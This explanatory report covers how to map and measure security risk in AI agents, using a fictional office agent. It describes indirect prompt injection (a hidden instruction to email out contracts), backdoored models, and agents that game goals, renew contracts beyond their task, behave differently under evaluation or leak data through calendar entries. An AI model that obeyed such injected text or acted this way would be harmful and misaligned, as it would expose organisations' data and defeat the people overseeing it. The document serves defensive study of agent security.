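# Measuring and Mapping Security Risk in Agentic AI Systems

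## What agents, security risk and measurement are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan and use tools to act without a person directing every step. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves any action to the reader, an agent can look up an order, write to the customer about it and file the correspondence, possibly without anyone seeing these steps as they happen. Developers now build agents for programming, web browsing, customer support and office work.

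Computer security covers confidentiality (only the right people see information), integrity (nobody alters it without authority) and availability (systems work when people need them). Security risk is the possibility of harm to any of these, described by its likelihood and impact. An agent that reads mail from strangers may take in text that an attacker wrote, and if it can also access files and send mail, it has the means to do damage. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing a task in a way that nobody wanted. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. To follow that advice, organisations need a way to tell low-risk tasks from high-risk ones, but the agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

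### One cycle of an agent's work

For example, a mid-sized company has an office agent that reads 200 emails a day from outside the company, searches company files, keeps notes between sessions and sends email without anyone's approval. The company, the agent and every figure about them are fictional.

A supplier emails to ask when the company will pay an invoice. The email's arrival is a trigger, a condition that starts the agent working. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security officers, defines the harness, also known as scaffolding, as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. After the trigger, the harness assembles an input for the model from the developer's standing instructions (answer routine questions from suppliers, refer complaints to a manager), the text of the email, and whatever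 the agent's memory holds about this supplier, perhaps a note that its accounts department prefers short replies. The memory outlasts the session, so a note that the agent stores on Monday can affect what it does on Thursday.

The model uses this input to produce a plan: find the invoice, check the payment date, and reply. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this role the planner, and the role that carries out each step the actor. In a simple agent, a single model fills both roles.

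The model cannot open files itself, so it writes a request to use the file search tool. The harness runs the search if the agent's permissions cover the folder, then adds the result to the model's input. The model finds the payment date there and writes a request to send an email. File search is a retrieval tool, which brings information in, while the email tool is an execution tool, which changes something outside the agent. A more cautious company would require human approval before the email tool runs. The office agent has no such step, so the harness sends the reply immediately. The agent then stores a note that it answered the supplier, and the cycle ends.

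Nobody wrote this sequence down beforehand. If the search had returned two invoices with the same number, the model might have run another search, sent the supplier a question or picked one without checking. Kim and colleagues place agents on seven dimensions of flexibility. The office agent is at the flexible end of several, because it takes in arbitrary outside data, executes actions as well as retrieving information, works out its own sequence of steps and keeps memory across sessions. In their account, flexibility trades off against security, because each of these capabilities gives an attacker another way into the system or another action to take once inside.

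### Indirect prompt injection and hijacking

Suppose that one of the day's 200 emails comes from a fraudster and looks like a query about a delivery. The fraudster has added an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, to find the current customer contracts and send them to an outside address. An employee would not see the instruction, and would be unlikely to follow it if they did. The model receives it as text, in the same input as the developer's instructions.

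The trouble comes from that shared input. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests agents for this weakness. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in one input, and it describes this as an old computer security problem in which systems fail to keep the two apart. If the model treats the fraudster's line as part of its task, it requests the file search and then the email tool, and the harness carries out both requests within the agent's ordinary permissions.

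The fraudster had no access to the contracts and relied on the agent's. When someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them, security engineers call it a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the logs of such an incident look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every logged action.

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads while working, such as an email or web page. Agent hijacking occurs when the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's. CAISI uses both names for the attack as a whole, but the difference matters when counting, because an inbox could receive forty injections in a month without any of them hijacking the agent.

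The idea dates from early 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker can manipulate a model without talking to it directly, by placing text where the model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service and on applications they had built themselves on GPT-4. They also listed further possibilities, including an assistant that reads emails containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out by email. The office agent is in the same position. An agent that copies an injection into its notes carries it into later sessions, even after the email has gone. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also pass the injection on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

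The weakness persists after three years of newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. This shows that all 13 could be hijacked, but not how often an attack on the office agent would succeed. The models differed sharply in how many successful attacks the contestants found.

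### Three sources of agent risk

Agents face security risks other than injection. In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. The notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), concentrates on risks that come from the machine learning model inside the agent. It leaves out flaws that agents share with all other software, such as a faulty login check, and people's use of agents to attack others. NIST's accompanying press release, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, names three sources of risk within that scope: adversarial data, insecure models, and harmful actions without adversarial input.

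Adversarial data is material that an attacker has prepared in order to steer the agent. The fraudster's email belongs here.

An insecure model is one that somebody compromised before the agent started work. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An office agent with such a model might answer email correctly for months, then send copies of attachments to an outsider whenever a message contains a certain harmless-looking phrase. Scanning the inbox for suspicious instructions would not help, because the message would contain none.

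The two documents differ over data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data. The notice groups it with adversarial attacks and puts deliberate backdoors in a separate category, whereas the press release gives it as the example of an insecure model. The press release's grouping is more useful to a company that buys its model from a supplier, because poisoned and backdoored models are both already defective on delivery and the buyer has much the same remedies against either. When comparing two organisations' tallies of agent risks, it still helps to check which grouping each one uses.

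Agents can take harmful actions without adversarial input. One form is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. OpenAI describes a subtler case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's permissions, but signing a new contract was not part of its task.

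CAISI treats the behaviour of an uncompromised model as a security risk, rather than a plain malfunction, if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. By this test, the office agent would create a security risk if it were told to leave no email unanswered and replied to a customer's vague question by attaching the entire contracts folder.

The request drew over 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement both that agents present novel threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters chose whether to respond, so their agreement is better evidence of opinion in the field than of the size of the threats.

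### The vocabulary of risk

When NIST announced its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), it listed four elements of a classic risk assessment: threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. Two related terms are asset, the thing at stake, and residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the office agent |
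|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value that harm could reach | The customer contracts |
| Threat | A person, event or behaviour that could cause harm | A fraudster who writes to the company |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets the threat reach the asset | The model may follow instructions in an email, and mail leaves without approval |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is, over a stated period or number of chances | The chance that contracts leave the company this way within a year |
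| Impact | How bad the harm is if it happens | Lost customers, legal costs |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | What remains once a person must approve every attachment |

A likelihood should be stated with the period or number of chances it covers, because the figure can mislead badly without one. Suppose each outside email has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hijacking the office agent, an invented figure that seems negligible. The agent reads 200 of these emails a day, or 73,000 a year. If the emails are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^73,000, or about 52%.

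Impact depends on whose asset it is. Route Fifty's *How to measure security?* (2009), a trade-press report on the work of NIST researcher Jansen, quotes him as saying that the same platform could be adequate for one organisation and inadequate for another, even if their data is equally sensitive.

Likelihood and impact also vary separately. When CAISI's staff tried several malicious tasks on agents built on a 2024 model, stealing a large amount of user data had a low success rate. They still warned against dismissing it, because it would do far more harm than sending a harmless email. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script succeeded often and was also highly consequential.

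OpenAI uses a term similar to residual risk, "effective blast radius", for the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The term covers impact but not likelihood. OpenAI's example shows why some risk always remains. An approval step can stop an agent from sending a message, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or block every other way the contents might get out.

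### Mapping, measuring and kinds of number

Mapping a risk means finding where harm can arise and how it moves through the system. A map of the office agent would show outside text entering through the inbox and reaching the model, and company files leaving through the email tool. Someone who knows how the agent is built can draw this map without data on attacks, and researchers have published such maps for agents in general. Measuring a risk means establishing how likely the harm is and how large it would be. NIST's framework for managing AI risk places security assessment under its Measure function. Many people also hold that an organisation cannot manage a risk it has not measured, but that stronger claim needs a separate argument.

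Not every number about risk comes from measurement. For example, three documents about the office agent might each contain an 8. In the first, a tester reports that the agent followed injected instructions in 40 of 500 test emails, or 8%. In the second, the company's security officer expects 8 serious attempts on the inbox next year. In the third, a consultant rates the email tool 8 out of 10 for severity.

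The tester's 8% is a measurement, the result of observing something by a stated procedure that another tester could repeat. It holds for those 500 emails and for the agent as it was that day. The security officer's figure is an expert estimate. It comes from judgement, but it refers to events the company can count, so in a year the officer will know how far off it was. The consultant's rating is a score, which comes from a rule that assigns points to features of the tool. Another consultant might apply the rule differently and give a 6 instead of an 8, and counting next year's attacks could not show which rating was right.

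The numbers also use different kinds of scale, and the scale determines which arithmetic is valid. An ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, gives an order but no meaningful distances. Jansen regarded the low, medium and high impact ratings under the US Federal Information Security Management Act as subjective. According to Route Fifty, he warned that giving them numerical rankings can blur the line between qualitative and quantitative measures.

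Averaging risk ratings can give a different result from averaging the losses they represent. Suppose a low rating means a loss under €10,000, medium a loss up to €1 million and high anything above that, and the ratings are numbered 1, 2 and 3. If one incident costs €5,000 and another €9 million, their ratings are 1 and 3, which average to 2, or medium. The losses themselves average about €4.5 million, which is well within the high range.

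Money does not have this problem because it is on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero. A loss of zero means no loss, €2 million is twice €1 million, and losses can be meaningfully added and averaged. The tester's percentage is also on a ratio scale, so 8% is twice 4%. Unless the consultant's scoring rule was designed to give scores these properties, an 8 out of 10 is worse than a 4, but the scores don't show by how much.

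## The argument that unmeasured risk cannot be managed

The claim that nobody can manage a risk without measuring it usually circulates as a slogan. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Managing a risk means ranking it against other risks, then reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting it, and checking that any safeguards worked.
2. Each of these tasks involves a comparison.
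3. Comparisons require measurement.
4. Therefore, nobody can manage a risk without measuring it.

The list of tasks follows ordinary practice. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk, includes mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting among the possible responses to a high-priority risk. Priority depends on impact, likelihood and the resources available.

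The tasks do seem to involve comparisons. To decide whether to worry more about fraudsters' emails or about the agent attaching the wrong file by itself, the fictional company with the office agent has to compare the two risks. If it transfers a risk by buying insurance, it compares the premium with the losses it would otherwise bear. If it accepts a risk, it judges that the risk falls within its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to get its work done. To check a new email filter, it compares the agent's behaviour with and without the filter.

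The step from comparison to measurement is a problem because it supports two different claims. The strong claim is that risk cannot be managed without numbers. The weak claim is that nobody can justify a ranking, or show that a safeguard worked, without some estimate, even a rough or verbal one.

The strong claim is false as it stands. The company's security officer can rank the theft of customer contracts above a badly worded reply to a supplier without putting a number on either. But a ranking doesn't show whether one serious risk deserves more money than three moderate ones, or whether a filter is worth €20,000 a year. The weak claim is harder to reject, because an officer with no estimate at all could give no reason for the ranking.

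### Where the saying comes from

People have credited the saying "you can't manage what you can't measure", or the idea behind it, to the physicist Lord Kelvin and to the management writers Peter Drucker and W. Edwards Deming. Kelvin said something related about science, Drucker apparently never said it, and Deming said the opposite.

Kelvin, then Sir William Thomson, said in an 1883 lecture on electrical units to the Institution of Civil Engineers that knowledge without numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Gooday's *The Morals of Measurement*, a history of Victorian electrical practice, quotes the remark. The longer extract in Today in Science History begins "In physical science" and grants that such knowledge may be a beginning. Kelvin was describing how to learn a physical subject, and he made no claim about running an organisation. Even in physics, people worked with temperature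 and electric current long before they had settled what their instruments were measuring.

The Drucker Institute's *The Drucker Quote Library* lists the saying under "Not a Drucker quote". Drucker did value measurement, and the library quotes a passage in which he treats measured results as feedback on both the work and the planning behind it. But he also saw the limits of measurement. In *The dark side of measurement*, Marlow quotes Drucker advising a chief executive in 1990 that the executive's first role was to build relationships and mutual confidence, which nobody could measure or easily define.

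Hunter, in *Myth*, traces the Deming quotation to a sentence in Deming's book *The New Economics*, which the Deming Institute places on page 26 of the third edition. The sentence begins "It is wrong to suppose that" and ends by calling the idea "a costly myth". The slogan leaves out both parts.

Deming supported the use of data. Hunter points out that he recommended control charts, which help managers tell ordinary variation in a process from a real change. He also recommended a cycle of planning, doing, studying and acting. But he objected that managers must also make decisions about things they cannot measure. Henry Mintzberg, another management writer, similarly advises managers to measure what they can, take seriously what they can't, and manage both thoughtfully.

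Software engineers have had the same argument. The textbook chapter *About Management* lists the saying as its first fallacy, while accepting that managers need to know how much, when and how well. It reports that software metrics generally ranked near last in surveys of the tools managers used. Managers evidently ran software projects without many metrics, which counts against the strong claim that management requires measurement. However, the surveys don't show how well they ran them.

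Deming and Drucker both rejected the strong claim, though their names give it much of its authority. The saying could still be true despite its doubtful origins. Neither man's remarks conflict with the weak claim, and Deming's cycle depends on comparing results with a plan.

### Measurement in the NIST framework

NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* explains that the framework has four functions.

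| Function | What it covers | Example from the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance | The company names the person who answers for the agent and states what losses it will bear |
| Map | The system's purpose, setting, parts and possible effects | The security officer traces how outside email reaches the model and how files can leave |
| Measure | Testing, assessing and monitoring the mapped risks | A tester sends the agent emails that contain hidden instructions |
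| Manage | Setting priorities, responding to risks and recovering from incidents | The company adds an approval step and plans what to do after a leak |

NIST expects most users to put governance in place and then start with mapping, but it allows the functions to be carried out in any order and recommends going back and forth between them. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. The company could therefore turn down an agent that reads strangers' email and controls the payroll before anyone had tested it. It would then be managing the risk without measuring it, even though the framework includes a function for measurement.

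The Measure function is also broader than its name suggests, because it accepts qualitative and mixed methods as well as quantitative ones. NIST tells organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. It also tells them to consider other ways of tracking a risk when the available techniques are inadequate. For example, the company using the office agent might have no reliable test for a backdoor planted in the model. It could record this gap in its risk register, which lists identified risks with their ratings, safeguards and owners, and make someone responsible for reviewing unexplained outgoing messages.

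An organisation that begins with the most significant risks has to rank them before it has measured any. It can only base that ranking on rough judgement, so the framework depends on the kind of estimate that the weak claim describes.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the framework, states that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. A company that has never tested its agent cannot treat the lack of known hijackings as evidence of safety, but it has no evidence of great danger either.

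Other parts of the framework do need estimates. NIST wants organisations to show that a system's residual risk does not exceed their tolerance, which requires some idea of the size of both. It leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, and concedes that where people cannot yet specify one, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable. NIST is now revising the 2023 text.

### Safeguards that work at any probability

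Engineers can often reduce a risk without knowing how likely it is. They can give a program only the access its task requires (least privilege) and separate it from other systems so that damage cannot spread (isolation). If the office agent does not need the customer contracts, removing its access to them limits the harm from a hijacking, whether hijackings happen daily or once in ten years. The company only needs to know that the change makes some outcomes better and none worse.

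Much of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is about safeguards of this kind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released it on 1 May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend minimal privileges, separate domains for high-risk agents, and phased deployment that gradually widens an agent's access. They also want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions require human approval.

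One of their scenarios shows why limits on access matter. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The organisation could have prevented much of this by granting less access, without forecasting the attack.

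The agencies also warn that methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving, and that results may change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Until the methods mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is a sensible policy for managing a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

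However, the same agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to apply safeguards accordingly. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a human as well for high-stakes ones. Sorting actions into these groups requires an estimate of their risk.

Restrictions are also harder to choose when they have drawbacks. If the office agent must consult contracts to answer customers, the company has to weigh the usefulness it would lose by removing that access against the harm it would avoid. It also has to find out whether the restriction works, since a misconfigured permission may block nothing. The agencies themselves recommend regular tests of whether agents can get around their safeguards. Least privilege and isolation therefore refute the strong claim, but the weak claim still holds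 wherever a safeguard has drawbacks or might fail.

### Gaming the measure

Measuring a risk can also lead people to manage it worse. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, when discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

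Suppose a manager promises the office agent's developers a bonus for cutting the hijacking rate measured by the tester from 8% to below 1%. The developers look through the 40 emails that succeeded, find that most use the same few phrases, and write a filter that blocks those phrases. In the next test, none of the 500 emails succeeds. A fraudster who words the instruction differently still has about as good a chance as before, and the result may make the company less careful.

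A risk figure may mislead even when staff do not intend to game it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good result may not show how they behave in ordinary work. NIST lists gaming, oversimplification and unexpected reliance on a measure among the pitfalls of risk measurement.

The company could make the test harder to game by keeping the test emails secret from the developers, replacing those emails regularly, and having someone else run the test. NIST recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and it recommends evaluating the metrics too. These steps don't make a target immune to gaming, but a company that stopped testing would have to rely on the developers' assurance that the agent was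 secure, which is easier to give than a good test result. Goodhart's law is a reason not to base a decision on one fixed number, but it doesn't show that managers would do better with no estimate.

### Measurement as reduced uncertainty

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, answers many claims that something is unmeasurable by changing what people expect of a measurement. In *How to Measure Anything* (2007), he defines measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, based on observation and expressed as a quantity. An observation that narrows the range of plausible values therefore counts as a measurement, even if the result isn't exact.

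By this definition, even a small test of the office agent is a measurement. Suppose the tester sends 20 emails with hidden instructions, chosen at random from a large collection, and none of them hijacks the agent. If more than about 14% of the emails in the collection could hijack it, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. Almost any rate might have seemed plausible to the officer before the test, but high rates now look implausible, at least for emails of that kind.

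Hubbard's definition makes the saying easier to defend, partly by weakening it. If any observation that narrows a range counts as measurement, then "no management without measurement" no longer requires precise figures and comes close to the weak claim. It still requires a quantity, which Deming and Mintzberg would not always insist on. The definition also helps little with harms that nobody has thought of, because there is no range to narrow. For those, NIST has procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it.

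To judge whether a measurement is worth making, Hubbard also asks whether it could change a decision and how much the better decision would reduce expected costs. Decision theorists call this expected reduction the value of information.

For example, the company is considering a rule that a person must approve every attachment the office agent sends. The figures here are invented and separate from the earlier ones. The rule would cost €40,000 a year in staff time, and a leak of contracts would cost €500,000. For simplicity, the rule would stop every such leak in this example. The officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is easy to hijack, in which case the yearly chance of a leak is 20% and the expected yearly loss is €100,000. Otherwise the agent is hard to hijack, the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, and the expected yearly loss is €5,000.

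| Choice | Cost if easy to hijack (30%) | Cost if hard to hijack (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | €100,000 | €5,000 | €33,500 |
| Approval rule | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |

Without further information, the company should not adopt the rule, since €33,500 is less than €40,000. If a perfect test could show which kind of agent it has, the company would adopt the rule only if the agent was easy to hijack. Its expected cost would then be 0.3 × €40,000 + 0.7 × €5,000, or €15,500. The test would therefore be worth up to €18,000, the difference between €33,500 and €15,500.

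Real tests make mistakes, so suppose this one is right 80% of the time for either kind of agent. Among 100 companies in the same position, 30 would have agents that are easy to hijack, and the test would flag 24 of them. It would also wrongly flag 14 of the other 70. The 38 companies with flagged agents would adopt the rule at €40,000 each. Of the 62 companies without the rule, 6 would each face an expected loss of €100,000 and 56 would each face one of €5,000. Before the price of the test, the average expected cost per company would be €24,000, which is €9,500 less than without a test. The test is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than €9,500.

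By the same calculation, a company can skip the test when no result could change its decision. If the approval rule cost only €4,000 a year, for example, it would be cheaper than going without it, even if the agent was hard to hijack. Cheap restrictions on an agent's access are often worth adopting whatever a test would find, which is why the agencies can recommend them before anyone has good figures.

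Calculations like this invite false precision. The expected cost of €33,500 is less exact than it looks because it depends on the officer's guess of 30%. At 37%, the approval rule would be cheaper. An officer who would accept anything from 15% to 50% should report an expected cost between about €19,000 and €53,000. The rule's €40,000 price falls within this range, so the decision is still open and a test might settle it. NIST similarly asks for measures of uncertainty alongside performance results. False precision is therefore a fault in reporting, which people can correct by giving the range and the assumptions that matter most. They may not do so, particularly when a manager has asked for a single figure.

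### How developers rank agent risks

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how people who build agents set priorities. They interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. All had worked on agents for end users and had dealt with the agents' risks in some way. The products included agents for customer support, information technology and corporate services.

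In a questionnaire before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various agent risks were to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. The developer then drew a diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes and consequences and the safeguards against each.

The developers mostly ranked risks by what they expected to happen to the product. They considered how well the agent would do its task (14 of the 35 developers), whether people would adopt it (13), failures in live use (12), compliance with regulations (11), and fit with business objectives (9). They also thought about how ready they were to deal with a risk. Fourteen considered how confident they were in the agent's robustness, and one of them played down a type of error because newer, larger models no longer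 seemed to make it.

Nine interviewees considered how hard a risk would be to reduce. One ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Lee and colleagues put this finding under a heading about risks that are harder to "measure and mitigate", but the interviews they report there concern only mitigation, so they are not evidence that developers prioritize unmeasured risks.

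These developers managed risks but showed few signs of formally measuring them, which is further evidence against the strong claim. They limited which tools an agent could use, checked its outputs, and required users to confirm some actions. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is.

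Ten developers in the study also struggled to assess agent risks. One, who worked on an agent for legal and compliance tasks, said there was "almost no way" to call an output correct or incorrect. Another could not get enough test examples specific to the client's field. Others doubted that standard benchmarks would reflect live use. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers therefore had limited means of knowing which safeguards they needed and whether the ones they had built were sufficient, which is the difficulty the weak claim predicts.

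The counts show how many developers raised a point in an open conversation, so they are not rates for the profession. The developers all came from one company, and their experience of addressing risks probably made them more alert to them than most. If so, developers elsewhere may have even less basis for deciding whether an agent's safeguards are good enough.

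## Why agent security risk is hard to quantify

The IBM developers who struggled to assess their agents' risks faced two kinds of difficulty. Some are limits in principle, which no amount of testing can remove. Others are gaps that more tests, better records or agreed definitions could fill. An organisation that confuses the two may pay for data that won't help, or abandon a question it could have answered with more data. Both kinds of difficulty affect computer security in general, and agents add several more.

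### Limits shared by all computer security

Manufacturers can rate a safe by how long it resists an attacker with particular tools. In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin concluded that software could not have a similar rating for the foreseeable future. A thicker steel door takes longer to cut through, but software is brittle, because one bug can let an attacker bypass defences that would otherwise have held.

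Attackers also choose where to attack. Suppose outside text can reach the fictional company's office agent through ten channels, such as email bodies, attachments and calendar invitations. The safeguards stop 99.9% of malicious instructions on nine of these channels and 50% on the tenth. (All figures about the company are invented.) If attacks were spread evenly across the channels, the safeguards would stop about 95% of them. But an attacker who finds the weak channel will use only that one, so the company should plan for 50%. Testers can search for weak channels, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

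Attackers' attempts are also not independent, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will use it again. The earlier estimate of a 52% yearly chance of a hijacking assumed that each of 73,000 emails had the same, independent chance of causing one, which gives an average of 0.73 hijackings a year. If hijackings came in batches of ten, the same average would mean only about a 7% chance of any hijacking in a given year.

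In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Even if ten thousand test injections fail to hijack the office agent, the next one might succeed.

Herley also concluded that new attacks can add safeguards to the list of necessary ones, but no evidence can remove any. Suppose a consultant claims that no office agent is secure unless a person approves every email it sends. To refute this, the company would need an example of an agent that is secure without approval, and no observation can show that an agent is secure. The list also does not give the company a systematic way to decide which safeguards matter most.

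Spring, Moore and Pym replied to this kind of pessimism in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017). They argued that common complaints about the field rest on a view of science that philosophers have largely modified or rejected, and that security researchers can make progress through structured observation and explanations that they check in several ways. Their reply does not refute Herley's asymmetry, but it suggests asking narrower questions. Before paying for an approval step, the company needs to know whether the step reduces the share of malicious emails that succeed in extracting contracts. It can test that, even though nobody can test whether the step is necessary for security.

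Engineers can also sometimes prove that a program has a particular property, given certain assumptions. This is harder for agents, according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's response to CAISI's request for information. The model's logic is opaque and varies from run to run, so engineers struggle to determine which states the system can reach or to list everything it might do wrong. Li and colleagues recommend surrounding the model with ordinary, verifiable code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces. A company could then verify that its email tool rejects every address outside an approved list, even though it could not prove that the model will never try one.

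In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 on quantifying security. He found that the validity of most methods was unclear because researchers had seldom checked them against data from working systems, though they could have. Many had also borrowed assumptions from other fields without good evidence that those assumptions held in security. The survey is too old to show whether later methods are better, but the AI developer Anthropic (2026) wrote in its response to CAISI that agent security is improving and that there is no agreed way to measure by how much.

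### Different behaviour on the same input

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. An agent's memory and surroundings add further variation. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera point out in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) that an agent may therefore respond differently to identical inputs. The email that hijacks the office agent on Monday may fail on Tuesday, after an unrelated search has returned different files.

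Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In more than 500 benchmark runs, agents given the same task under identical conditions frequently produced different outcomes. The response gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, which would let a customer get around the refund policy by asking again. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. The models came out between early 2024 and late 2025, so the exact results may not hold for newer ones.

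A single test result is hard to interpret when an agent's behavior varies. The tester found that 40 of 500 emails, or 8%, hijacked the office agent. That result could come from a predictable agent that always follows those 40 emails and always ignores the other 460, or from an erratic agent that has an 8% chance of following any of the 500 each time it reads one. If a fraudster picks one of the emails at random and sends it ten times, the chance of at least one hijacking is still 8% for the predictable agent but about 57% for the erratic one. The predictable agent is also easier to repair, because its developers can study the 40 emails that work.

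Running each test several times would tell the two agents apart. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times, which reveals large inconsistencies but can easily miss small ones. For example, an email that hijacks the agent one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing in all five runs.

The tester should also vary the email. Princeton's researchers found that agents often coped well with a tool that timed out or returned garbled data, yet failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Results from 500 exact wordings may therefore be a poor guide to the 501st. The researchers recommend rephrasing instructions, changing data formats and deliberately introducing faults. With enough runs and variations, the company can estimate how often its agent goes wrong on the kinds of email it has tried. More testing can narrow this part of the uncertainty, and the main obstacle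 is cost. However many runs it does, the company still cannot know what the agent will do with one particular email tomorrow.

### The number of possible action sequences

Suppose the company expands the office agent to 12 tools. If the agent can call any tool at any step, it has 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences of five calls. A thirteenth tool would raise that number by almost half. These counts leave out the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in for each call, such as a search term or an email address. With 12 tools and only ten possible arguments for each, the number of sequences rises to about 24.9 billion. Testing each one once, at one test per second, would take about 790 years.

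Ghosh and colleagues list four challenges in assessing agent risk: coverage and automation, threat discovery, impact quantification, and dynamic risk evolution. Coverage requires systematically exploring what an agent can do. Doing this by hand is too slow, and building automated tools that generate meaningful attacks is, in the researchers' view, an open problem.

In their own case study, they tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. They devised 22 attack scenarios, prepared 21 attacks for each, and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They checked each run at three points, which gave 6,930 measurements. The assistant was relatively easy to test because it carries out its steps in a fixed order and no model decides which tool comes next, which is partly why the researchers chose it. The office agent, which picks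 its own steps, would need more tests for the same coverage.

However, the number of sequences overstates the problem. Most of the 248,832 are pointless or harmless, and many are equivalent for security purposes. To find out how contracts might leak, the tester can focus on sequences that include a tool able to send information out of the company. If two of the 12 tools can do that, the tester can set aside the 100,000 sequences that include neither. The company could also require approval for any use of those two tools after the agent has opened a contract. This rule would apply to all the remaining sequences, including untested ones.

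But this approach depends on knowing which tools can send information out. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A tester who had classed the calendar as an internal tool would have excluded the sequences in which the agent used it to send information out. Ghosh and colleagues call this second challenge threat discovery. Combining a model's reasoning with tools and outside data produces failures that are hard to list in advance, even when each component's weaknesses are known.

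It therefore remains uncertain how much of the agent's dangerous behaviour the tests have covered. More tests and better grouping can increase coverage of known dangers, but they can't show what percentage of all dangers is covered, because nobody knows the total. No amount of testing can remove this limit, although having people outside the development team look for unexpected routes to dangerous behaviour makes it less likely that an obvious one goes unnoticed.

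### Model, application and authority

The same injected instruction can cause much more harm at one company than at another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. They argue that risk arises from the combination of the model, the application around it, and the authority people delegate to it.

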